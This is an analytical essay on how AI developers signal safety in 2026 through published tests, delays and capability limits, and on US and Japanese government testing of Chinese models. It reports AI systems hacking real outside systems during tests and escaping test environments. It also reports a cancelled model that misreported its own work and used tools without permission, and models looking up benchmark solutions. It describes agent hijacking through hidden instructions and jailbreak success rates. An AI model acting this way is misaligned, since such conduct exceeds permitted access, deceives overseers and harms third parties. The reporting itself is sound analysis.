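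The count covers only published tests, and developers may have run others that they kept private. It gives a small variant of an old model the same weight as a new flagship. A developer that published thorough tests of its two main models but nothing on 38 minor versions would score 5%, even if most of its users were on those two. The period begins in 2021, when hardly any developer in any country published such results, so the overall percentage could hide a recent improvement.

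The biggest limitation is that SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies. Without the same count for American companies, it is unclear how much of the silence is specific to Chinese ones. The closest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which scored eight American and Chinese developers in December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored substantially higher than xAI, Z.AI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The lower five had major gaps in their risk assessment disclosures, safety frameworks and whistleblower protections.

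Two of those five companies are American, so the index doesn't support a simple claim that American developers are open and Chinese ones secretive. The leaders also had lapses. Anthropic's latest round of risk assessment, for example, had no trial measuring how much the model helped human participants with a dangerous task. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI, and its criteria reflect that. A hospital choosing a model might care much less about whistleblower policies than about tests that the index leaves out.

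### Why silence ought to count as bad news

Economic theory predicts much more disclosure than SemiAnalysis found. Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) argued that sellers who can prove their product's quality will usually do so, because buyers will otherwise assume the worst.

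Suppose developers' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, each developer knows its own model's score, and buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect on average. If nobody published anything, buyers would pay 50 for every model. A developer with a score of 80 could gain 30 by publishing, and every other developer above 50 would gain something too. Once they had all published, the silent developers would range from 0 to 50, so buyers would pay them only 25. Silent developers above 25 would then have a reason to publish, which would push the price for the rest down to 12.5, and so on until nearly all had published.

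A cost of disclosure stops this process early. Say that testing a model and publishing the results costs 10. Let *x* be the score at which a developer is indifferent between the two choices. Publishing earns it *x* − 10, while silence earns it the average score of the silent developers, which is *x*/2:

*x* − 10 = *x*/2, so *x* = 20

Developers that score above 20 publish their test results, and the rest stay silent and receive 10. Publishing costs 10, so a developer with a score of 30 earns 20 by publishing, instead of the 10 it would get by staying silent. One with a score of 15 would keep only 5 if it published, so it does better by staying silent. Buyers are right to treat silence as bad news, because every silent developer is in the bottom fifth.

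The threshold is always twice the cost of disclosure. In the SemiAnalysis count, 96.4% of releases had no matching result. For cost alone to keep that share of developers silent, disclosure would have to cost about 48, or nearly half of what buyers would pay for a perfectly safe model. The comparison is loose because SemiAnalysis counted releases, not developers. Still, publishing safety tests seems very unlikely to cost close to half the value of a frontier model, so some other assumption must be wrong.

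The theory assumes that every developer has results and that buyers know this. The system card for DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released in December 2025, mentioned no pre-release safety tests, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the company might have run some without sharing them. This doubt protects silent developers. If half of the developers in the example had never tested their models, and buyers couldn't tell which half, then even if publishing were free, buyers would pay silent developers about 41 and only 29% of developers would disclose. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) gives some reason to think that missing tests are common in China. Several people its researchers spoke to argued that American limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for testing.

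For a safety score of 80 to be worth more to a developer than a score of 20, buyers also have to be willing to pay for safety. Safety was not among the reasons the House committee gave for American companies' use of Chinese models. Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, while Chinese regulators concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content. A developer whose most important audience is such a regulator gains little by publishing the results of a biological-weapons test.

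In Grossman's and Milgrom's work on disclosure, sellers can withhold information but can't mislead buyers. AI developers have no common scale for safety, such as a score from 0 to 100, so a developer can mislead by publishing results only from tests that its model passes.

Weak demand is probably the main reason developers publish so little about their safety tests, because it would keep even a developer with excellent results from publishing them. It would also explain why some Chinese companies began to publish more in late 2026, when American agencies and lawmakers were giving customers new reasons to ask about the safety of Chinese models. The timing is only suggestive, though, because Chinese officials were planning new AI legislation in the same months, which could also have prompted the companies to publish more.

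### What developers have promised

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Z.AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish policies explaining how they would test their models for severe risks and what they would do about any they found. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that four more companies joined later and that twelve had published such policies by 2025. The twelve included the large American laboratories, South Korea's Naver and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company.

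In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released a domestic set of commitments with 17 signatories, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The alliance belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) found in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that these commitments closely resembled the Seoul ones. They described compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy worldwide, and wrote that none of the Chinese companies that signed them had fulfilled them by October 2025.

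They also noted that DeepSeek was missing when the Chinese commitments were renewed, in slightly expanded form, at a Shanghai conference in July 2025. A reader disputed this in a comment under the article, saying that the supposed renewal was only the alliance's plan for future work, that no company had yet signed it, and that DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments. If the reader is right, DeepSeek's absence means little. But a company's description of its own procedures is much weaker evidence than a test result, and DeepSeek's card for V3.2, published five months later, mentioned no safety tests.

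A developer could also keep a promise to test its models without publishing any results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes safety tests that CAICT and the alliance run themselves, so some Chinese models have probably been tested more than their developers have reported.

### What changed in late 2026

Tencent launched Hy4 on November 4 and promised to release the weights and a system card "in the coming days". It released both on November 20. According to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), a Chinese news report, the card explains how Tencent evaluated the model's safety and gives the results and known risks. Thorbecke wrote that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in a system card.

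Anyone downloading Hy4 could read the card first, which SemiAnalysis found to be very rare. People who used the model in Tencent's own products after the launch had to wait 16 days for it. Tencent described the card as a continuation of its practice of publishing safety information with its models, but the page it released with the August preview's weights had no safety results.

Tencent's launch announcement also shows why readers should compare a safety document with the developer's advertising. The company named cybersecurity and biological safety as its priorities. It also promoted Hy4's progress towards "Recursive Self-Improvement", meaning AI that helps to improve AI, and reported that the model had already optimised the training infrastructure for smaller models. Concordia AI counts a model's ability to improve itself as part of the risk of losing control, so an evaluator would want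 the chapter on risks to cover the progress that Tencent advertised as a strength.

DeepSeek instead paid for an outside assessment by Concordia AI, which compared the August version of V4 Pro with its predecessor and with models from Z.AI, Moonshot and OpenAI. Concordia AI found that the model could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The model did better than the human baseline on some biological tests, and Concordia AI concluded that it might help with laboratory troubleshooting or interpreting DNA sequences. It avoided persuading people on harmful topics much more often than its predecessor did, but still clearly less often than the other companies' models.

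With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Some foreign coverage emphasized safety gaps despite this openness to testing. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese AI-safety group had found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, but the headline was about the gaps, which included exploiting holes in monitoring and following deceptive instructions during long tasks.

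The main weakness of the commissioned assessment is that it came late. The "0813" in the model's name suggests that the version dates from August 13, and Concordia AI published its findings more than three months later, on November 26. If that version is among the 857 models SemiAnalysis reviewed, the assessment could add at most one model to the 31 with published results, and none to the nine that had results by launch.

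A week after the assessment, DeepSeek published its systemic risk policy. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reported that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sets stricter safety requirements for releasing the most advanced models. Concordia AI had tested the same areas. The EU's code of practice also lists them as systemic risks for developers to assess, along with radiological and nuclear weapons, so DeepSeek may have written the policy partly for European regulators and customers. The policy resembles what the Seoul signatories promised, although DeepSeek was not one of them. When DeepSeek next releases a major model, outsiders will be able to judge the policy by whether test results appear with the weights.

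### When developers report their own failures

System cards cover tests that went roughly as planned. In the summer of 2026, American developers also had to explain several that didn't. The best known was the OpenAI test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models were also at fault because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to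 hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

These reports differ in some ways from a voluntary safety test. Hugging Face's staff were investigating the attack on their systems, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long. Anthropic had more choice about how much to say, and its criticism of its own models' behaviour is better evidence of candour than the fact that it reported the break-ins.

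Last Week in AI (2026) reported that two members of Congress cited OpenAI's disclosure on July 23 when they introduced a bill that would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve all materials from the incident and wrote that the company had failed to confirm that its testing environment was secure. Two weeks later, OpenAI published new development standards and revealed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks after the incident.

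The simple example leaves out this kind of legal trouble, which disclosure can bring. Unlike the fixed cost of 10 in that example, it is greatest for the developers with the worst news, who already had the most reason to keep quiet. A legal duty to report would reduce the disadvantage of being candid. Hashim writes in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* that the proposed Frontier Act would require all the developers it covers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, called the Hugging Face attack a "preview of the catastrophic risk this technology can pose".

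The effect abroad is harder to judge. In December the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published Ma's article on Chinese companies' new safety measures. Ma accused "some" of hyping the risks of Chinese open models, and cited the argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that American companies should pause development only as part of a global move that included China. Ma did not mention the American break-ins, though they were an obvious way to attack American safety claims. This is only one article, but it suggests that candour had neither won Ma over nor provided Ma's main argument.

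Ma wrote much more favourably about a disclosure by the Chinese developer MiniMax. The company had reported that its new M4 model could chain together software vulnerabilities to escape from its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure, and it strengthened its defences as a result. An expert quoted in the article treated such disclosures as signs of transparency and responsibility. They can also be good advertising. In the same announcement, MiniMax reported that M4 had broken modern cryptographic schemes with no publicly known breaks. American developers benefit in the same way when they reveal how dangerous their models could be, because a model that can break into a company must also be good at computer security.

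Disclosing safety problems probably made the American laboratories' claim to control their models less credible and their claim to report problems honestly more credible. Foreign customers may not distinguish between these claims. A ministry comparing suppliers can now read in detail how Claude broke into outside systems, but it will find no safety results for most Chinese models. If it treats missing results as evidence of safety, it will conclude that the developers who disclosed the most are the most dangerous.

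## Delaying models and limiting their capabilities

Besides publishing test results, a developer can show that it takes safety seriously by delaying a model, cancelling it or leaving it weaker at a dangerous skill. In the second half of 2026, two American and four Chinese developers held back models or capabilities in ways that they or commentators linked to safety.

### When restraint is convincing

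Delaying a model or limiting its capabilities works as a costly signal only if careless developers would not do the same. Any developer benefits from being believed, whether through sales, job applicants or lighter regulation. A delay therefore persuades outsiders only if careless developers would lose more from delaying than they would gain from being believed, and careful developers would lose less than they would gain.

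Suppose a developer gains 100 from being believed, and that a careful developer loses 60 by delaying a model while a careless one loses 130. The careful developer has a net gain of 40 if it delays. The careless one would have a net loss of 30, so it releases its model on time, and customers can tell the two apart. If both would lose 60 by delaying, both have a net gain of 40, so the careless developer copies the careful one and customers learn nothing from the delay.

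| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being believed | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of a delay, when costs differ | 60 | 130 |
| Gain or loss from delaying | +40 | −30 |
| Cost of a delay, when costs are equal | 60 | 60 |
| Gain or loss from delaying | +40 | +40 |

If every developer delayed, customers would eventually notice. If half of all developers are careful, a customer who saw a delay would then see only a 50% chance that the developer was careful. That much trust is worth about 50 to the developer, less than the 60 it loses by delaying, so it would no longer gain by delaying to impress customers.

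When a developer delays a model to show that it takes safety seriously, the size of its loss matters less than how much more a careless developer would lose. A delay that costs a company billions is weak evidence if a careless company would have lost the same amount. A careful company may lose less because it values the safer model that results, while a careless one gets nothing for the lost time. The losses also differ if the delay lasts until the model passes a hard test, since a developer that neglected safety will take longer to pass. With a fixed end date, both wait the same number of days.

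In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal that governments send. A government sinks costs when it has already incurred them by the time outsiders see the signal, as when it spends money to mobilise troops, whether or not it ever fights. A leader who publicly vows to defend an ally is instead tying hands, because the leader will suffer politically only for backing down. An AI developer that cancels a finished model has sunk the cost. One that promises to wait before using its next model is trying to tie its hands, and the promise is only as credible as outsiders' ability to catch the company breaking it.

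### OpenAI's cancelled model

In September, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

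OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It did not set a later date and instead planned to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

OpenAI had other models to sell when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which limited the cost. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before. By November, Artificial Analysis was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited only weeks for a better model than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also lost whatever it had spent on training GPT-6.1, minus anything it could reuse.

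The decision looks partly like ordinary quality control. A developer that cared little about safety might have made the same one, because an agent that misreports its own work and uses tools without permission is a bad product as well as an unsafe one, and paying customers would soon have complained.

The public admission is harder to explain that way. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as the best-aligned model in the world, and within the month it acknowledged that the next version was more deceptive. A company that cared only about its image could have skipped a version number and kept quiet. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have announced the cancellation unprompted, because the Journal's story, written with Jain's cooperation, came out first. The public can confirm that GPT-6.1 was never released, but has to rely on OpenAI's account of the test results.

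OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. It also moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The pause is weaker evidence of care because state attorneys general were already involved, and almost any company would have paused something in that situation.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the decision did not follow such an emergency. He wanted time to improve the security around the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its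 latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Its existing products stayed on sale.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's review of Anthropic, published a few weeks earlier, gives his view some support. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks as it did in three months in 2025.

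But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development, think the six-week delay will have a tiny effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of the delay, but noted that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. Most of Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so a training run that starts in January should use better methods than one that started in November.

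A commitment by Anthropic sounds smaller but could matter more. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. AI models now do some of the work of developing their successors, so each wait would delay the next round of improvement. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Both figures are medians from wide ranges, and the model behind them can only be rough because it covers events that have never happened.

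| Measure | Median postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, if kept up | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait, which Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones |

In Fearon's terms, the 14-day wait ties Anthropic's hands rather loosely. Amodei described it as an experiment, so the company could drop it without admitting it had broken its word. Much of the promised six-week delay also still lay ahead in early December.

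The forecasters estimated how long the delay would postpone danger, not how much it would cost Anthropic. Launching a product six weeks late could lose a lot of sales and still barely change when a dangerous capability arrives. Even so, a careless company could probably accept setting its research back by a few days. The transfer of staff is a better way to tell careful companies from careless ones, because a company that doesn't care about alignment gets little in return for 100 engineers' time, while one that does care gets work it wanted anyway.

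Outsiders cannot see whether a training run has started, but Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who have roughly the access of an employee. They could check what the company's chips were running and what its transferred staff were working on between November and January. If the evaluators publish what they find, the company's claim of a delay will become one of the easier claims of restraint to verify.

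### Four Chinese cases

Z.AI's restraint was the easiest to observe. The company announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for about two weeks. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it wanted to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards first. It also planned to offer the most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying open weights.

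Z.AI had reason to be cautious. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, the company reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to vetted organisations, scored 78.0%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.AI had rewarded the model in training for finding security flaws, and that its ability to exploit them rose more than the company intended.

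Delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights probably cost Z.AI very little. Customers could use the model from the first day through subscriptions of $18 to $168 a month or through a programming interface. People who would otherwise have run it on their own computers had to wait or pay Z.AI. The company may not have gained much from those payments, however. In eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst predicted that growing use of AI agents would increase Z.AI's computing costs and losses. Z.AI also released the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still withholding those of the main model.

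Anyone could check whether the weights were available, but not how thorough the assessments were. The company had named an approximate release date in advance, and a careless competitor could have waited two weeks without losing any more. This case resembles the example in which both developers pay 60.

Tencent and Moonshot limited what their models could do, with no end date. Chang reported that Tencent restricted the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to reduce the risk of misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research. The restriction probably makes the model worse at legitimate security work, such as finding bugs in a customer's own software. That would put Tencent at a disadvantage to Z.AI, a direct competitor that is advertising this skill and launched GLM-5.3 with a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities identified in open-source projects.

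Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a developer weakened its model on purpose. They can test Hy4 and read its system card, but a low hacking score could mean that Tencent limited the training data or that it failed to build a better model. Good performance at ordinary programming combined with unusually poor performance at hacking would be stronger evidence, because the two skills overlap.

Moonshot's claim would be easier to test if the company supplied more detail. Thorbecke reported that Moonshot had reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not how or by how much. The earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.AI's tests. If K3.1 Pro scored clearly lower on the same test while improving elsewhere, inability would be a poor explanation for the lower score, because Moonshot had already built a model that scored higher. The reduction may have lost Moonshot security customers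 to other developers, but the number is unknown.

Alibaba's case is the weakest of the four. The company added guardrails to its latest flagship and has kept the more powerful version closed indefinitely. Thorbecke counted this as a sign that Chinese companies were becoming more serious about safety, but did not quote a safety reason from Alibaba. Anyone can confirm that the weights are unavailable, but withholding them may have made Alibaba money. Even a company with no interest in safety would have good reason to do the same, since it can charge for every use of a closed model and rivals can't copy it.

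### Marketing, or a shortage of chips

Sceptics suspect that restraint is marketing, or that developers present commercial decisions as safety measures. Each of these cases has a possible commercial explanation.

| Decision | What outsiders can confirm | Commercial reason for the same decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | The model never appeared | An unreliable product, or too few chips to run it |
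| Anthropic delays pretraining | Little, unless evaluators publish their findings | A normal gap between training runs |
| Z.AI holds GLM-5.3's weights | When the weights appeared | Two weeks as the only supplier |
| Tencent limits Hy4's training data | The model's scores, but not their cause | An excuse for weak results |
| Moonshot reduces Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber capability | Any drop from Kimi K3 | Easier sales to wary foreign customers |
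| Alibaba keeps its stronger model closed | The weights are unavailable | Revenue from a closed model |

Scarce computing power, as an explanation for delaying models, fits OpenAI best. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary safety pause with staff and hoped that rival laboratories would join. At the time, heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had left OpenAI so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company without enough chips gives up less by slowing down, and cancelling a model two weeks later would have spared OpenAI another surge in demand. But it launched Sol and Luna within those two weeks, which would be odd if it was trying to keep demand down.

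A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) raised the obvious suspicion that Anthropic had no training run ready to start. The commenter suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining one group of models and be about to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is plausible, since Siddiqui noted that researchers had recently resigned and issued public warnings about AI companies. But an employee would be more likely to expose an outright lie than a generous description of a normal schedule, which they might not think worth reporting.

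Investors do not seem to have regarded the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Share prices move for many reasons, especially so soon after a debut, so the rise doesn't prove that the delay did the company no harm.

The developers reply that they are making real sacrifices. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points to follow its mission. Altman also said that the shift towards safety would have a cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He thought the shift was still worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

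Altman's answer partly concedes the sceptics' point, because marketing also aims to win confidence. Amodei is just as open about the benefits. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". His essay also proposed legislation that would let the government block dangerous training runs at any company, and having just delayed one of his own makes his lobbying more persuasive.

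The restraint may still be sincere. A costly signal is supposed to benefit the company that sends it, and the careful developer in the example gains 40. The objection holds only where a careless company could have done the same thing without giving up any more, as with Alibaba's closed model and probably Z.AI's two weeks. It is weaker against Anthropic's transfer of staff.

A company's record over several years would be better evidence than any one decision. Mowshowitz (2026), a persistent critic of Anthropic, described its record as mixed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wrote that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. In other cases, he added, circumstances force its decisions in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

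A company gives up less by proposing that everyone slow down than by taking any of these measures. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. OpenAI gives up nothing until someone adopts that proposal, which would then bind its competitors as well. Such a rule would also address the worry that a company slowing down alone hands its lead to a rival.

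### What a delay is worth once people can download the model

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its built-in safeguards, so the value of a delay depends on what the developer does with the time. Z.AI intended to spend part of its two-week delay strengthening GLM-5.3's safeguards. Stronger safeguards help ordinary users who leave them in place, but they do little to stop determined attackers, who have the most reason to remove them. Restricting sensitive functions to verified users has the same weakness, because an attacker with an unrestricted copy does not need to apply for access. Z.AI's security assessments could have been more valuable, but only if a bad result would have stopped the release. The company suggested that it did not expect a bad result by announcing the approximate release date beforehand.

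A delay can also give defenders a head start, which nobody can undo by altering the model. If maintainers repair a flaw in a program before the weights are released, attackers can't use the model to exploit it afterwards. Two weeks is a short time for this, since maintainers starting from scratch would have had to repair about 174 vulnerabilities a day to clear all 2,436 in Z.AI's ledger.

Once a model can be downloaded, limits on its training data are harder to undo than refusals. A little retraining can stop a model from refusing, but teaching it a skill it never learned takes more work. Tencent's limits on Hy4 may therefore hinder attackers for longer than Z.AI's delay, although the limits are much harder for outsiders to confirm. The protection also depends on what other developers release, because an attacker who finds that Hy4 performs poorly at hacking can download GLM-5.3 instead.

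## Government tests of foreign models

Z.AI advertised GLM-5.3's hacking skills with its own test scores, which governments could check because the model's weights are public. CAISI, the testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, published six assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. According to NIST, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick created the centre out of the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. It has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, so a hospital in Brazil would want to know how far the centre's results depend on who ran the tests.

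### How a test runs

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models and to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI chooses the American models for comparison, and that choice can decide the result. When it compared costs for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) excluded American models that performed much worse or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

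Next, the testers need a working copy of the model. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on the centre's own cloud servers, using Z.AI's recommended settings. They reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores to check their setup. For the mathematics tests, they also used a prompt from Z.AI, because scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. They accessed the closed American models through the developers' APIs.

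To measure what American models can do, CAISI tests them without their outer layer of safeguards, so that refusals don't hide a dangerous skill. To measure the safeguards themselves, it tests the American models as the public gets them, with both the outer layer and the built-in one. The Chinese models have only built-in safeguards in both kinds of test. CAISI did not try retraining any model to remove its built-in safeguards.

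Some results are easy to score. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the vulnerability, and must build the most powerful attack it can. A program runs the attack and checks which of 16 goals it achieved, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Refusals are harder to score, so CAISI uses other AI models to judge whether an answer complied with a harmful request.

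A high score can also come from cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up a solution online in three cases and its o3 in one. It found no such cases for DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528. If the testers had not read the logs, they would have credited the American models with skill they had not shown.

A mistake in the set-up can distort results far more, as Japan's AI Safety Institute found when testing GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that the model first averaged 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The logs showed that in 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that runs and scores its attack. The institute then changed three settings related to whether the model could reason and see its earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34,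 almost 14 times the first result, and GLM-5.2's rose to 3.37.

Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, tells anyone reproducing its scores to use the model's highest reasoning setting. But the Japanese testers looked for a mistake because the first result surprised them. A tester who expects a foreign model to do badly has less reason to check a bad score. Reproducing the developer's own results first, as CAISI does, is a good safeguard against this.

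Testing also takes time. The Center for a New American Security has urged the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment covering jailbreaks and agent hijacking within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to Huxiu. CAISI took 22 days to finish its assessment of GLM-5.2 and another nine to publish it. A 72-hour deadline would make a government more likely to publish a figure like the 0.61.

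### The DeepSeek study of 2025

CAISI published its first study of Chinese models on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

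The security results attracted more attention. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. CAISI had extended AgentDojo, a public framework for testing this, with attacks that try to run code on the user's computer, steal a database or send phishing emails automatically. In the DeepSeek study, agents that used R1-0528, the company's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents that used leading American models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

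NIST's announcement gives only the ratio for hijacking, without the underlying rates that a buyer also needs. A factor of 12 could mean 60% against 5%, or 1.2% against 0.1%. The announcement gives both rates for jailbreaking. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. For requests such as phishing messages and malware, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gave similar ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models.

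CAISI also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate and misleading. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. Because CAISI ran the weights itself, the answers can't have come from a filter on DeepSeek's website. A foreign company that hosts the model would therefore get them too.

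The Chinese government can count the training behind such answers as *anquan* work, while the US government can count it as a defect. The training matters a great deal to a publisher or a school, but hardly at all to a company that wants help with spreadsheets.

The cost finding is the most fragile because comparing different models could have favoured DeepSeek. One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5 mini. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* noted that CAISI had paired DeepSeek's model with a smaller American one and acknowledged the limits of the comparison.

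NIST published the findings with a statement from Lutnick, who said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This was fair for hacking, where GPT-5 solved 73.5% of Cybench tasks and DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40%, according to scores CAISI published in December. But the two models scored nearly the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, with 89.8% for GPT-5 and 89.0% for V3.1. V3.1 also did better than Opus 4 on both mathematics tests, and better than gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, at fixing real software (54.8% against 42.6%).

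Lutnick also said that the study showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company, so its results are not evidence about models from France or South Korea. The hijacking result is a good reason not to give R1-0528 access to a company's email, and it would be just as good a reason if DeepSeek were American.

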